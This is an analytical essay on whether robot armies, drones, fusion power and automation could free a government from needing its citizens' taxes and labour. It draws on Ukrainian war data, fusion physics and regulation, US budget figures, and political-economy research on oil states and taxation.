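Factories already make flying drones by the million. Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone this year. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its onboard camera. Russia planned to make 7.3 million of them in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Both FPV figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *В этом году в Украине произвели 8-9 миллионов FPV-дронов* (2026).

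The United States is far behind Ukraine in the number of drones it acquires. After a contest in September, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the leading suppliers (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). If Zelensky's figure is right, Ukraine makes that many in a little over two days. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the United States spent more than $6 billion on unmanned systems over the past year. Most of the 25,000 systems delivered to Central Command are defences against drones, and only about 1,300 are attack drones. The Pentagon also plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be operating by October 2027 (ExecutiveGov 2026, *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*).

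Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown quickly. They completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The defence ministry contracted for 25,000 of them in the first half of the year, and Zelensky announced production of 50,000 for the full year, according to Developments Today's *Ground robots are becoming a larger part of Ukraine’s war effort* (2026). The government wants robots to handle all frontline supply.

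Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry things. Lesia Bidochko, a researcher on Ukraine's drone industry, reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) that about 95% of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are deliveries or evacuations, and 2% are combat. The brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but their share of all medical evacuations is at most 0.3%, according to soldiers cited in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

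Armed robots have already done some fighting in Ukraine. In April Zelensky said that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without infantry, which he called the first such case (The Insider, *Robots in arms*, 2026). One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days (Lowy Institute, *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*). A much larger attack near Lyman in late October seems to have gone badly. Russian sources say that drones destroyed the 28 armed robots involved, but Ukraine had not confirmed this by early November (Defence24, *28 robots for an assault?*, 2026).

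Many robots don't last long. A manufacturer said in a late 2025 interview that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day, Bidochko reports. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Losing the six was plainly worth it, because nobody else died. But Ukraine can accept such losses only because it can replace the robots.

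Bidochko counts at least 20 models of ground robot that Russia is documented to have used in combat, but Russia runs far fewer missions with them than Ukraine does. It is unclear how many Russia has lost. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych points out that one Ukrainian count puts the losses at over 4,000 in 2026 alone, while the General Staff's own tally since 2022 is 3,213. Figures from either side in this war should be treated with some caution.

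Humanoid soldiers barely exist. Foundation Future Industries, an American company that wants to build them, has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has deployed about ten robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. It had hoped to build 10,000 by the end of 2026, but its factory can make 300 to 500 a year. Ukraine tested two of the robots in supply and reconnaissance work away from combat. The trials showed that such robots need stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). In late October the company was late paying its staff.

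China is much better placed than the United States to make humanoids. It has about 85% of the world market, according to Punto Informatico's *Pentagono ordina i primi robot soldato per le missioni ad alto rischio*, and dominates the supply of parts. Its army has used $3,000 robot dogs in urban-warfare exercises, according to Robot Today's trade article *Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. The United States banned imports of most new humanoid models in July and required American components to make up more than 65% of a robot's cost. Until American suppliers catch up, the American government would have to pay more for fewer machines or buy parts from its main rival to build a humanoid army.

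People still do much of the fighting and make nearly all the decisions. Ukraine says it killed or wounded 68,000 Russians in November and credits its drone forces with about 20,000 of them, nearly a third, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026). Other units use drones too, so drones' full share is probably higher. Firsov says that Russia still needs infantry to take ground, though it now sends two to four men at a time instead of 30 to 50. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants machines to replace a third of his frontline troops by the end of the year, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026). Mint, citing Reuters, adds that soldiers will remain essential for many tasks because the robots' mobility and output are limited.

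Soldiers who have left the trenches often still control the robots. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, Bidochko reports. Most so-called autonomous robots follow a set route or avoid simple obstacles, and a person makes the important decisions over a radio or satellite link that Russia tries to jam. In November Ukrainian soldiers reported that an AI-driven robot had travelled nearly 20 kilometres without help, but they had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. For now, each additional drone generally needs another operator, so a government that wanted 100,000 in the air at once would need roughly 100,000 people willing to fly them.

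## What fusion power would add

Fusion would probably add less to a government's independence than Patel's mention of it alongside robot armies suggests. Factories, AI chips and robots all run on electricity, and in Binder's model the electricity supply grows slowly, but other power stations could provide most of what fusion would.

### From plasma to the grid

Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At more than 100 million degrees they form a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus join, they become a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries off about four-fifths of the energy. In a power plant, the neutrons would hit and heat a thick wall around the plasma, called the blanket. As in a coal-fired plant, that heat would make steam to turn a turbine.

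Deuterium comes from water. Tritium has a half-life of about twelve years and hardly occurs in nature, so plants will have to make their own from lithium in the blanket. A neutron that hits a lithium nucleus can split it into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that can turn one neutron into two.

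Progress reports usually give a number called Q. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines it in *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) as the energy of the fusion products divided by the energy used to heat the plasma. A Q above 1 can sound like a working power station, but a plant loses energy at both ends. Its lasers or heaters waste some of the electricity they draw, and its turbines waste more than half of the heat. If e is the share of the electricity that reaches the fuel, and t is the share of the fusion energy that comes back as electricity, the plant breaks even only when

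Q × e × t = 1

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a government laser laboratory in California, is an extreme case. Its lasers draw around 400 megajoules of electricity to deliver 2 megajoules, according to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*, so e is 0.005. (AIP, the American Institute of Physics, gives 300 megajoules for the electricity.) If t is 0.4, NIF would need a Q of 500 to break even. Modern lasers could raise e to 0.2, which would lower the break-even Q to 12.5. Riccardo Betti, a physicist at the University of Rochester, told Physics World that a real plant would need a Q of at least 50 to 100. At a Q of 50, a plant with modern lasers would generate four units of electricity for each unit the lasers used.

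### Results and dates in late 2026

NIF has the best result so far. On 7 April 2025 its lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a fuel capsule and the fusion released 8.6 megajoules, a Q of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. A Russian news article from late November 2026, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза*, still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record. It also describes a new capsule in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually instead of forming a sharp layer. The new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

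The laboratory plans an upgrade that could produce more than 30 megajoules from 2.6 megajoules of laser energy, a Q of about 12, which would be a great improvement but still well short of Betti's range. A laser power plant would also have to hit about 600 targets a minute, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy*, whereas NIF fires about once a day.

AI has played a supporting role. In one demonstration, a language model took a designer's hand-drawn sketch of a capsule, set up the physics simulations and ran thousands of them to reach a new design. But the laboratory credits the 2025 record to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

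Most other large projects hold the plasma with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, and none of these has yet reached a Q of 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, expects to be the next to reach it, with a tokamak called SPARC. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start within months and that its design allows for a Q above 10. SPARC will not supply electricity, but the company expects a later plant, ARC, to turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 0.4 gigawatts for the grid in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

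Two other American companies have chosen different designs. Type One Energy plans a 400-megawatt plant in Tennessee and expects full startup by 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026). Helion is building a plant in Washington State that would fuse deuterium with helium-3 and recover electricity directly, without steam (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026).

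China's main project is BEST, a tokamak in Hefei. Workers had assembled more than half of it by October and should finish by the end of 2027, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). The newspaper, which the Communist Party owns, gives 2030 as the target for BEST's first electricity. The project's research plan is more modest. Its cautious scenario is a Q of about 1.5, with the first deuterium-tritium plasma by the end of 2030, according to Centrum.cz's *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny*. Q leaves out the electricity used by the magnets, cooling and pumps, so BEST could generate some electricity around 2030 and still use more than it generated.

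Europe will have to wait longer for fusion power. ITER, an international tokamak in France, should start in 2034 and may use tritium a few years later, according to *Harnessing energy from laser fusion* in Physics Today. ITER will not generate electricity, and its partners are still working on early designs for the plants that would follow.

The companies give the earliest dates, and companies raising money have a reason to be optimistic. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority thinks economically viable prototypes and wider use could be decades away, Centrum.cz reports. A takeoff could shorten that, but probably by less than it would shorten a software project, because even a well-designed machine has to be tested. BEST's schedule allows about three years between its first plasma and its first plasma with tritium.

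### Who owns it and who licenses it

Private companies run most of the American projects that aim to sell fusion power. The NRC counts 29 fusion companies in the United States. Proctor (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* that Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised about $4 billion, some 30% of all fusion capital, and puts China's state-directed funding at $6.5 billion to $13 billion.

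American regulators treat fusion much more lightly than fission. In 2023 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended rules that could have been stricter for some fusion plants than for others, but the commissioners chose to regulate all of them as users of radioactive material, like hospitals and particle accelerators. Congress wrote that choice into the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The Commission reasoned that the machines contain no material that could sustain a chain reaction. If something goes wrong, the fusion stops by itself, and the structure doesn't need emergency cooling afterwards.

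The NRC proposed its fusion rules in February 2026 and took comments until late May. It doesn't expect to finish them before 2027, and its legal deadline is 31 December of that year, according to the Clean Air Task Force's guide *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026). Forty states have agreements with the NRC that let them license radioactive materials themselves, and Tennessee and Washington have already used this power for Type One and Helion. In November New Mexico licensed Pacific Fusion to run a fusion machine in Albuquerque, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026).

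A site with more than about two grams of tritium will still have to show that an accident would expose people outside to no more than a small dose, or else prepare an emergency plan. Companies have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies of tritium on site, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram.

A government monopoly on fusion is therefore unlikely in the United States, at least by the legal route that Congress took with atomic energy in 1946. Companies own the designs and dozens of states can issue licences, so a president who wanted sole control would have to persuade Congress to reverse its recent law or seize the plants in an emergency. The federal government is still involved as a partner. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion in August (NNSA (2026)). The Tennessee Valley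 Authority, a federally owned power company, owns Type One's site. NIF exists mainly for weapons research, and in October 2025 scientists there exposed plutonium samples to a fusion burst to test how warheads would survive an attack.

In China, a state institute is building the leading fusion machine, so a government there would not have to take fusion away from anyone to become its main holder.

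### Selling the power or using it

In the bargaining model introduced at the start, A is what the state can produce without its people's cooperation. A fusion plant could raise A by earning money or by running machines, and the sizes of these two effects are very different.

A government could sell fusion electricity as oil states sell oil. A one-gigawatt plant running all year makes 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would earn about $440 million before costs at an assumed wholesale price of $50 each. The United States generates around 4.4 billion megawatt-hours a year, and selling all of it at that price would bring in $220 billion, about 4% of the more than $5 trillion that the federal government collects now. Oil can also be shipped to foreign buyers, while most electricity goes to homes and businesses on the same grid, so a government funded by power sales would still depend mostly on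 money its own people earned.

Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". In his argument, the income comes from what the machines make, and electricity is only one of the things they need. A government with fusion plants but no robots would have plenty of electricity but would still have to persuade people to work in its factories.

Capable machines would make electricity far more valuable. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, considers AI that uses no more power than a human brain, about 20 watts. One cent of electricity would then power work that costs hundreds of dollars today. The price of such labour would fall sharply as supply grew, but a state using the machines for its own purposes would not need to sell their labour.

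### What one gigawatt could run

How much fusion would add depends on how much power each machine draws. The figures below are based on a humanoid robot that uses 500 watts on average, including charging losses, and an AI chip that uses 700 watts, plus another 700 for its share of the server, network and cooling. The last two rows use Shulman's figures for the human body and brain as a rough guide to what better engineering might achieve.

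| What the plant runs | Watts each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with small onboard computers | 500 | 2 million |
| AI chips in data centres | 1,400 | 714,000 |
| Robots that each need a data-centre chip | 1,900 | 526,000 |
| Robots as efficient as a human body | 100 | 10 million |
| AI as efficient as a human brain | 20 | 50 million |

Shulman thinks a single H100, a recent chip, may already do about as much computation as a brain. If each chip could also do the work of a skilled person, the 714,000 chips would replace about 3 million office workers, because a chip can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. This estimate is as uncertain as Binder's figure for servers.

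The number of robots is more reliable and more relevant to an army. A force of 1.3 million robots, as large as the American military's active-duty force, would need 0.65 gigawatts in the first row's case and about 2.5 gigawatts in the third's. American power stations generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so even the larger figure is half a percent of the present supply. A government could run the force on a few gas-fired plants. A new source of energy might matter for the mines, smelters and factories behind the army, which would need much more power.

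### Solar and fission instead

Binder finds that an automated economy could grow a long way without fusion. Cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times its present size. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate. Without coal and gas, the economy could use solar panels, batteries and nuclear fission. At today's production costs, this would lengthen its doubling time from roughly one year to closer to two, because it would have to put more of its output into power equipment.

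Closing that gap is about the most fusion could do for growth. The gain could be large, since over six years an economy that doubles every year grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows 8-fold. But fusion would close the gap only if its plants were much cheaper to build than solar farms with batteries, and the early ones probably won't be. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority expects the first to be very expensive, with the magnets and the reactor structure among the main costs. Centrum.cz found nothing in BEST's published research plan to support claims that its electricity would be cheaper than coal.

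Sunlight will not run short for a long time. Shulman puts present human energy use at around 10 trillion watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 200,000 trillion. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would allow a thousandfold increase in energy use, or about ten doublings. By then the limit would be waste heat, since the planet can only radiate so much into space. Fusion would not avoid this limit and might reach it sooner, because a fusion plant adds new heat, while a solar panel mostly captures energy that would have warmed the ground anyway.

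Fission is further along than fusion. In 2026 the NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors, including the first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (NRC (2026)). In August the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. A base with its own reactor can keep working if the civilian grid fails or the grid's operators walk out, so fission, which already works, could give the armed forces much of the independence that Patel associated with fusion.

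### Why a ruler might still want fusion

Fusion's main attraction over solar power is that a fusion plant is compact, so guards could protect it more easily. A solar farm yields perhaps 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so one gigawatt would take around 100 square kilometres of panels, plus batteries and power lines. An angry population could do a lot of damage to something that size and so keep some leverage, as in the earlier example of sabotage. A solar farm would be less vulnerable to a foreign enemy, however, because one missile could disable a fusion plant but only a small part of the farm.

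Fusion also needs very little fuel. At the efficiency Commonwealth expects from ARC, a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 100 kilograms of deuterium and 150 kilograms of tritium a year. A coal plant of the same size burns around three million tonnes of coal a year. A ruler with water and lithium could therefore ignore a fuel embargo, but solar panels need no fuel at all and have to be replaced only every few decades.

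Fission leaves the United States dependent on foreign suppliers of enriched uranium. The country has less than 1% of the world's enrichment capacity, according to Scott Nolan, who has an interest in stressing the problem because his company, General Matter, hopes to open an enrichment plant in Kentucky in 2029 (WKMS's *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter's uranium enrichment operation* (2026)). But a one-gigawatt reactor uses only about 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so a government that feared an embargo could store enough for many years.

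Fusion also brings its own dependences. Plasma physicists who reviewed SPARC's early plans worried mainly about whether anyone could make its superconducting magnets, Shankland reports, and Commonwealth spent years developing them. China says it can now make all of BEST's core technology at home, including the magnets that passed their tests in June (Global Times, *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone, targets 2030 for first electricity output*, 2026). Neutrons will also wear out the parts nearest the plasma, so a plant will need a steady supply of specialised replacements. Until robots can make and fit these, the engineers who do so will have some leverage over the plant's owner. Robots that can do this work could also build solar panels and fission reactors.

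Tritium may be the hardest dependence to escape at the start. Most of the available supply comes from fission reactors, according to the NRC. ITER expects to have at most 4 kilograms on site. A one-gigawatt plant would burn that much in under ten days, so it would have to start breeding its own tritium almost at once, which no working power plant has yet done.

The breeding rate also limits how fast fusion could spread. Suppose a new plant needs 4 kilograms of tritium to start. If an existing one-gigawatt plant makes 5% more tritium than it burns, it will have a surplus of about 7.5 kilograms a year, enough to start another plant about every six months. With a surplus of 1%, it would need more than two and a half years. Until there are enough plants to supply one another, whoever controls the tritium from fission reactors can decide who gets to start a plant. The American government already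 makes tritium for its warheads in reactors that the Tennessee Valley Authority runs.

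## Taxes, labour and capital as a hold on government

The American government depends almost entirely on money that people earn or lend to it, and it needs millions of them to come to work. This dependence suggests that society has some leverage over the government today, although Aschenbrenner told Patel that it has none.

### What the government draws from its people

The Congressional Budget Office analyses the federal budget for Congress. Its *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) gives the latest complete breakdown of receipts, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

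| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% |
| Other | 183 | 3% |

Income and payroll taxes made up 84% of the total, and their share was probably slightly higher in fiscal 2026. Receipts that year reached a record $5.40 trillion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Individual income tax raised more than $2.8 trillion and corporate tax only $381 billion, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*. If payroll taxes raised the $1.83 trillion projected in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), individual income and payroll taxes together supplied about 86% of receipts.

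These percentages overstate how much the government relies on work, because income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits. If wages account for two-thirds of income tax, labour supplies about 67% of federal receipts, still almost eight times as much as corporate tax. Corporate tax fell from 3.5% of GDP in 1962 to about 1.2% in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President’s Budget in Historical Context*.

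Taxes don't cover all of the US government's spending. It spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 and borrowed $1.99 trillion of that, or 27 cents of every dollar. Its total debt passed $40 trillion in the summer. In October it borrowed $404 billion and collected $369 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026), though about $119 billion of the deficit came from paying November's benefits early.

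Lenders can legally refuse to lend to the government, and the Treasury has to care what they think. The Treasury spent the summer buying back long-term debt with money from cheaper short-term loans (Pringle, 2026, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt, the Treasury borrowed*). A JPMorgan analyst compared this to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". Interest on the public debt cost $1.14 trillion in fiscal 2026. The debt that outside investors hold is now larger than the economy, according to a budget watchdog quoted in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026). On a debt of about $32 trillion, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would eventually cost another $320 billion a year. The Federal Reserve could create dollars to buy the debt instead, but the public would then pay through inflation, which voters dislike.

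Aschenbrenner's own plan would increase this dependence at first. He told Patel that Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars for the AI project and that private investors would struggle to finance a trillion-dollar cluster. An extra trillion dollars would have raised the 2026 deficit by half.

The federal government also needs staff. It employed about three million civilians at the start of 2025, including postal workers, and that number fell by nearly a tenth over the year. State and local governments employ roughly 20 million more, including most teachers and police officers. The armed forces have 1.3 million people on active duty and some 750,000 in the reserves and National Guard.

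If that $7.4 trillion a year is Y in the bargaining model, then A, what the state can produce without people's cooperation, is tiny. The government's largest income from things it owns is probably the roughly $15 billion a year from oil, gas and other leases. That is about 0.2% of its spending, and even that depends on companies to do the drilling. As long as A is that small, the cost of coercion sets the limit on what people can demand.

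Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid cost $3.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, equal to 62% of federal revenue. Much of this goes to retired people, who have little labour to withhold and pay much less tax than workers do. They do well because they vote, and because workers expect to retire one day. This is some of the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, since it shows that a democracy can be generous to people it doesn't need. But it doesn't show that the generosity would survive if the government stopped needing workers as well.

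### Who can refuse

A government can need its people as a group even though no single person has any power over it. American employers deduct tax from wages before paying them, so a worker can't easily go on a tax strike. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of income taxed this way, but more than half of the income that only they report.

Refusal works better when many people do it together. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax, a flat local charge on almost every adult, in Scotland in 1989 and extended it to England and Wales in 1990. Millions of people didn't pay, a large protest in London became a riot, and the courts could not keep up with the cases. Thatcher lost office that November, partly because of the tax, and her successor replaced it.

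A few workers can have the same effect if nobody else can do their jobs. In January 2019, on the 35th day of a government shutdown, a handful of air traffic controllers stayed at home and flights backed up at LaGuardia airport in New York. President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. He was under other pressure too, but the timing suggests the absences mattered. In 1981, however, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers and kept a reduced schedule running with supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the strike failed because the government could replace the strikers well enough. AI could make that possible in many more jobs.

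### Why rulers bargain

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced this kind of dependence through a thousand years of European history. Rulers needed money and men for their wars, and the people who could supply these often got something in return. English kings called parliaments largely to ask for taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* builds on Tilly's argument and adds that states had reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

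Needing revenue didn't always make rulers listen to the people who supplied it, though. In Russia, where most wealth was land, the tsars and their landlords took what they wanted from serfs by force. Dutch merchants, who could lend their money elsewhere, largely ran their state. The tsars needed their peasants too, but peasants were much easier to force than merchants.

The political scientist Margaret Levi explains in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why even strong rulers often prefer to tax with consent. Collecting taxes by force means paying inspectors, informers and soldiers. People pay more readily if they think the state keeps its promises and their neighbours are paying too. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those who don't. The American government relied on it in the Second World War, when the number of income-tax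 payers rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million. It also commissioned a Disney cartoon in which Donald Duck learns to file his return. AI that could check every transaction would make consent less valuable to a tax collector, even without robots.

In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien model a ruler who wants revenue but also has his own policy preferences. Taxpayers can respond to a tax by moving or hiding their wealth, and the more easily they can do so, the more the ruler gains by giving them the policies they want.

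Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Merchants hold 100 in movable wealth, and they take 2% of it out of the ruler's reach for each percentage point of tax. A tax of t per cent then raises

t × (100 − 2t) / 100

The ruler's revenue is highest at a tax of 25%, which raises 12.5. Suppose he offers a concession, such as fair courts or a say over wars, and the merchants then remove only 1% of their capital for each percentage point of tax. The tax that raises the most is now 50%, which brings in 25, so the concession is worth up to 12.5 to him. Landowners can't move their land, so they would pay the same with or without the concession, and he has no financial reason to offer it to them.

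On this reasoning, lenders and highly mobile companies have the most leverage over the American government per dollar they provide. Ordinary wage earners provide most of the money and are least able to withhold it. Aschenbrenner was wrong that society has no leverage, but most individual taxpayers have much less than one would expect from the budget figures.

### What oil did

Oil is a good way to test the theory because a government can sell it without asking much of its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross ran regressions on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to see whether a country's oil exports predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

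Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale because of the oil alone. Mineral exports had a similar effect but farm exports did not, which makes sense if democracy depends on whether a government needs many people's work for its income. He found some support for two explanations: oil governments taxed lightly and spent freely, which weakened demands for a say in government, and they spent more on their armed forces.

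Ross tested the tax explanation more directly in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004). Countries became more democratic when taxes were high compared with the services people got in return, but high taxes alone did not have this effect. This suggests that people demand a say when they think they are getting too little for their taxes, and a ruler with oil can tax them less or give them more services.

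Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Oil may dominate a country's exports because bad government has ruined its other industries, and some oil states had autocratic rulers long before they produced oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by using data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as its own income from oil and minerals grew. They also compared producers with countries in the same region that didn't rely on resources. They found no resource curse, and in some tests resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

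Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data and models. They objected to the assumption that oil had the same effect for two centuries. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments took control of their oil and began to collect profits that foreign companies had kept.

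This explanation fits the timing, but many countries without oil became democracies around the end of the cold war, so part of the gap after 1980 may reflect those transitions rather than the effect of oil. Still, the explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that oil never mattered, because a ruler can ignore taxpayers only if the oil money reaches him.

Most of this research is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships, so it is less informative about whether a settled democracy would decay if it suddenly had another source of income. Norway found a huge oil field in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world, with high taxes and a public fund for its oil wealth.

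### From oil to machines

Several writers have applied the oil argument to AI. Binder warns that automation could turn every state into a petrostate, and compares citizens to the horses that worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that companies need people both to make things and to buy them, since about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did the work, people would lose influence as workers, consumers and taxpayers at the same time. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby for policies that speed up the change.

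In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior staff and eventually replacing managers too. They argue that once governments and companies earn their income from AI, they will have less reason to pay for schools, health care or anything else that makes people productive. Their model is oil states, some of which avoided this problem. Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, and Oman's rulers spent oil money on development after a rebellion had shown them the danger of neglect. To avoid the curse, Drago and Laine propose reducing AI's dangers without requiring a few people to control it, spreading AI widely so that it makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

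The analogy with petrostates depends on who owns the machines. Andersen and Ross found a resource curse only once governments collected the profits themselves. American AI companies are private, and the government gets only about 7% of its receipts from corporate tax, so automation could leave it poorer at first. If wages fell by half and nothing else changed, it would lose about a third of its receipts, or $1.8 trillion a year. Corporate tax would have to raise nearly six times as much as it does now to fill the gap. Meanwhile, the government would depend less on workers but more on lenders and AI companies. It would become like a petrostate only if it found a way to take a large share of what the machines earn.

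Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Qatar and Kuwait provide generous benefits and public jobs, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Equatorial Guinea reached a high GDP per person, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. People can therefore lose their influence over government and still be provided for. Gulf rulers probably provide for their citizens partly because they fear unrest, which a government with robot police would have less reason to fear.

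Supporting citizens generously could also cost a government much less in an automated economy than in an oil state. Binder estimates that an economy that gave half its output to people would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods they received. A ruler who cared even slightly about his citizens could make them rich. Oil states still have to buy weapons, machinery and expertise from abroad, which gives outsiders some influence over them. A state that could produce all of these itself would be freer from outside influence than any petrostate has been.

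### Why trade with anyone?

Patel doubted that a project with its own robot factories would trade with anyone outside it, because whatever people could pay would be "chump change". The standard economic answer is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot can make either 100 machine parts or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can make either 1 part or 5 meals. The robot gives up 2 parts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. If the robot's owner trades 1 part for each meal, the person gets 5 parts an hour instead of making 1, and the owner gives up 1 part per meal instead of 2.

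The argument works because robots are scarce, so an hour a robot spends cooking is an hour it doesn't spend making parts. Noah Smith, an economics writer, uses the same logic in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), where he argues that computing power will always be limited, so AI will do the most valuable work and people will do the rest.

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but wages may still be too low to live on, because nobody will pay a person more for a job than it costs to have a robot do it. Binder's $30,000 robot, running round the clock for five years, would cost about 70 cents an hour, or perhaps $1 with electricity and repairs. A person who worked as well as the robot could then earn at most $1 an hour, and someone a tenth as productive could earn at most 10 cents. At that price, the roughly 320 billion hours that Americans work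 each year would be worth at most $320 billion, compared with roughly $19 trillion in pay and benefits now. Workers could therefore cost the state at most about $320 billion a year by refusing to work.

The state might not bother to collect that gain, because someone has to find the workers, let them into the building, check their work and prevent sabotage. If this costs more than $8 per person for an eight-hour day, robots are cheaper.

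A low wage would not matter much if prices fell just as far. If robot labour also cost $1 an hour, and a meal took one minute of it and nothing else, an hour's pay at $1 would buy sixty meals. But food also needs land, water and energy, which robot factories and data centres would use too. If a field could earn more as a solar farm than it does growing wheat, the price of wheat would have to rise for the field to stay in wheat. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people could struggle to afford necessities in an economy that was very rich by the usual measures.

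This is roughly what happened to horses. They could still do useful work after tractors and trucks arrived, but the work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People have a great advantage over horses because they vote and own property, including land.

People would have more valuable work to sell during the early boom that Binder expects, or if some essential task resisted automation. Some customers will always prefer a human babysitter or singer, but those customers would mostly be other people, and refusing to work would give babysitters and singers little leverage over a government that wants drones.

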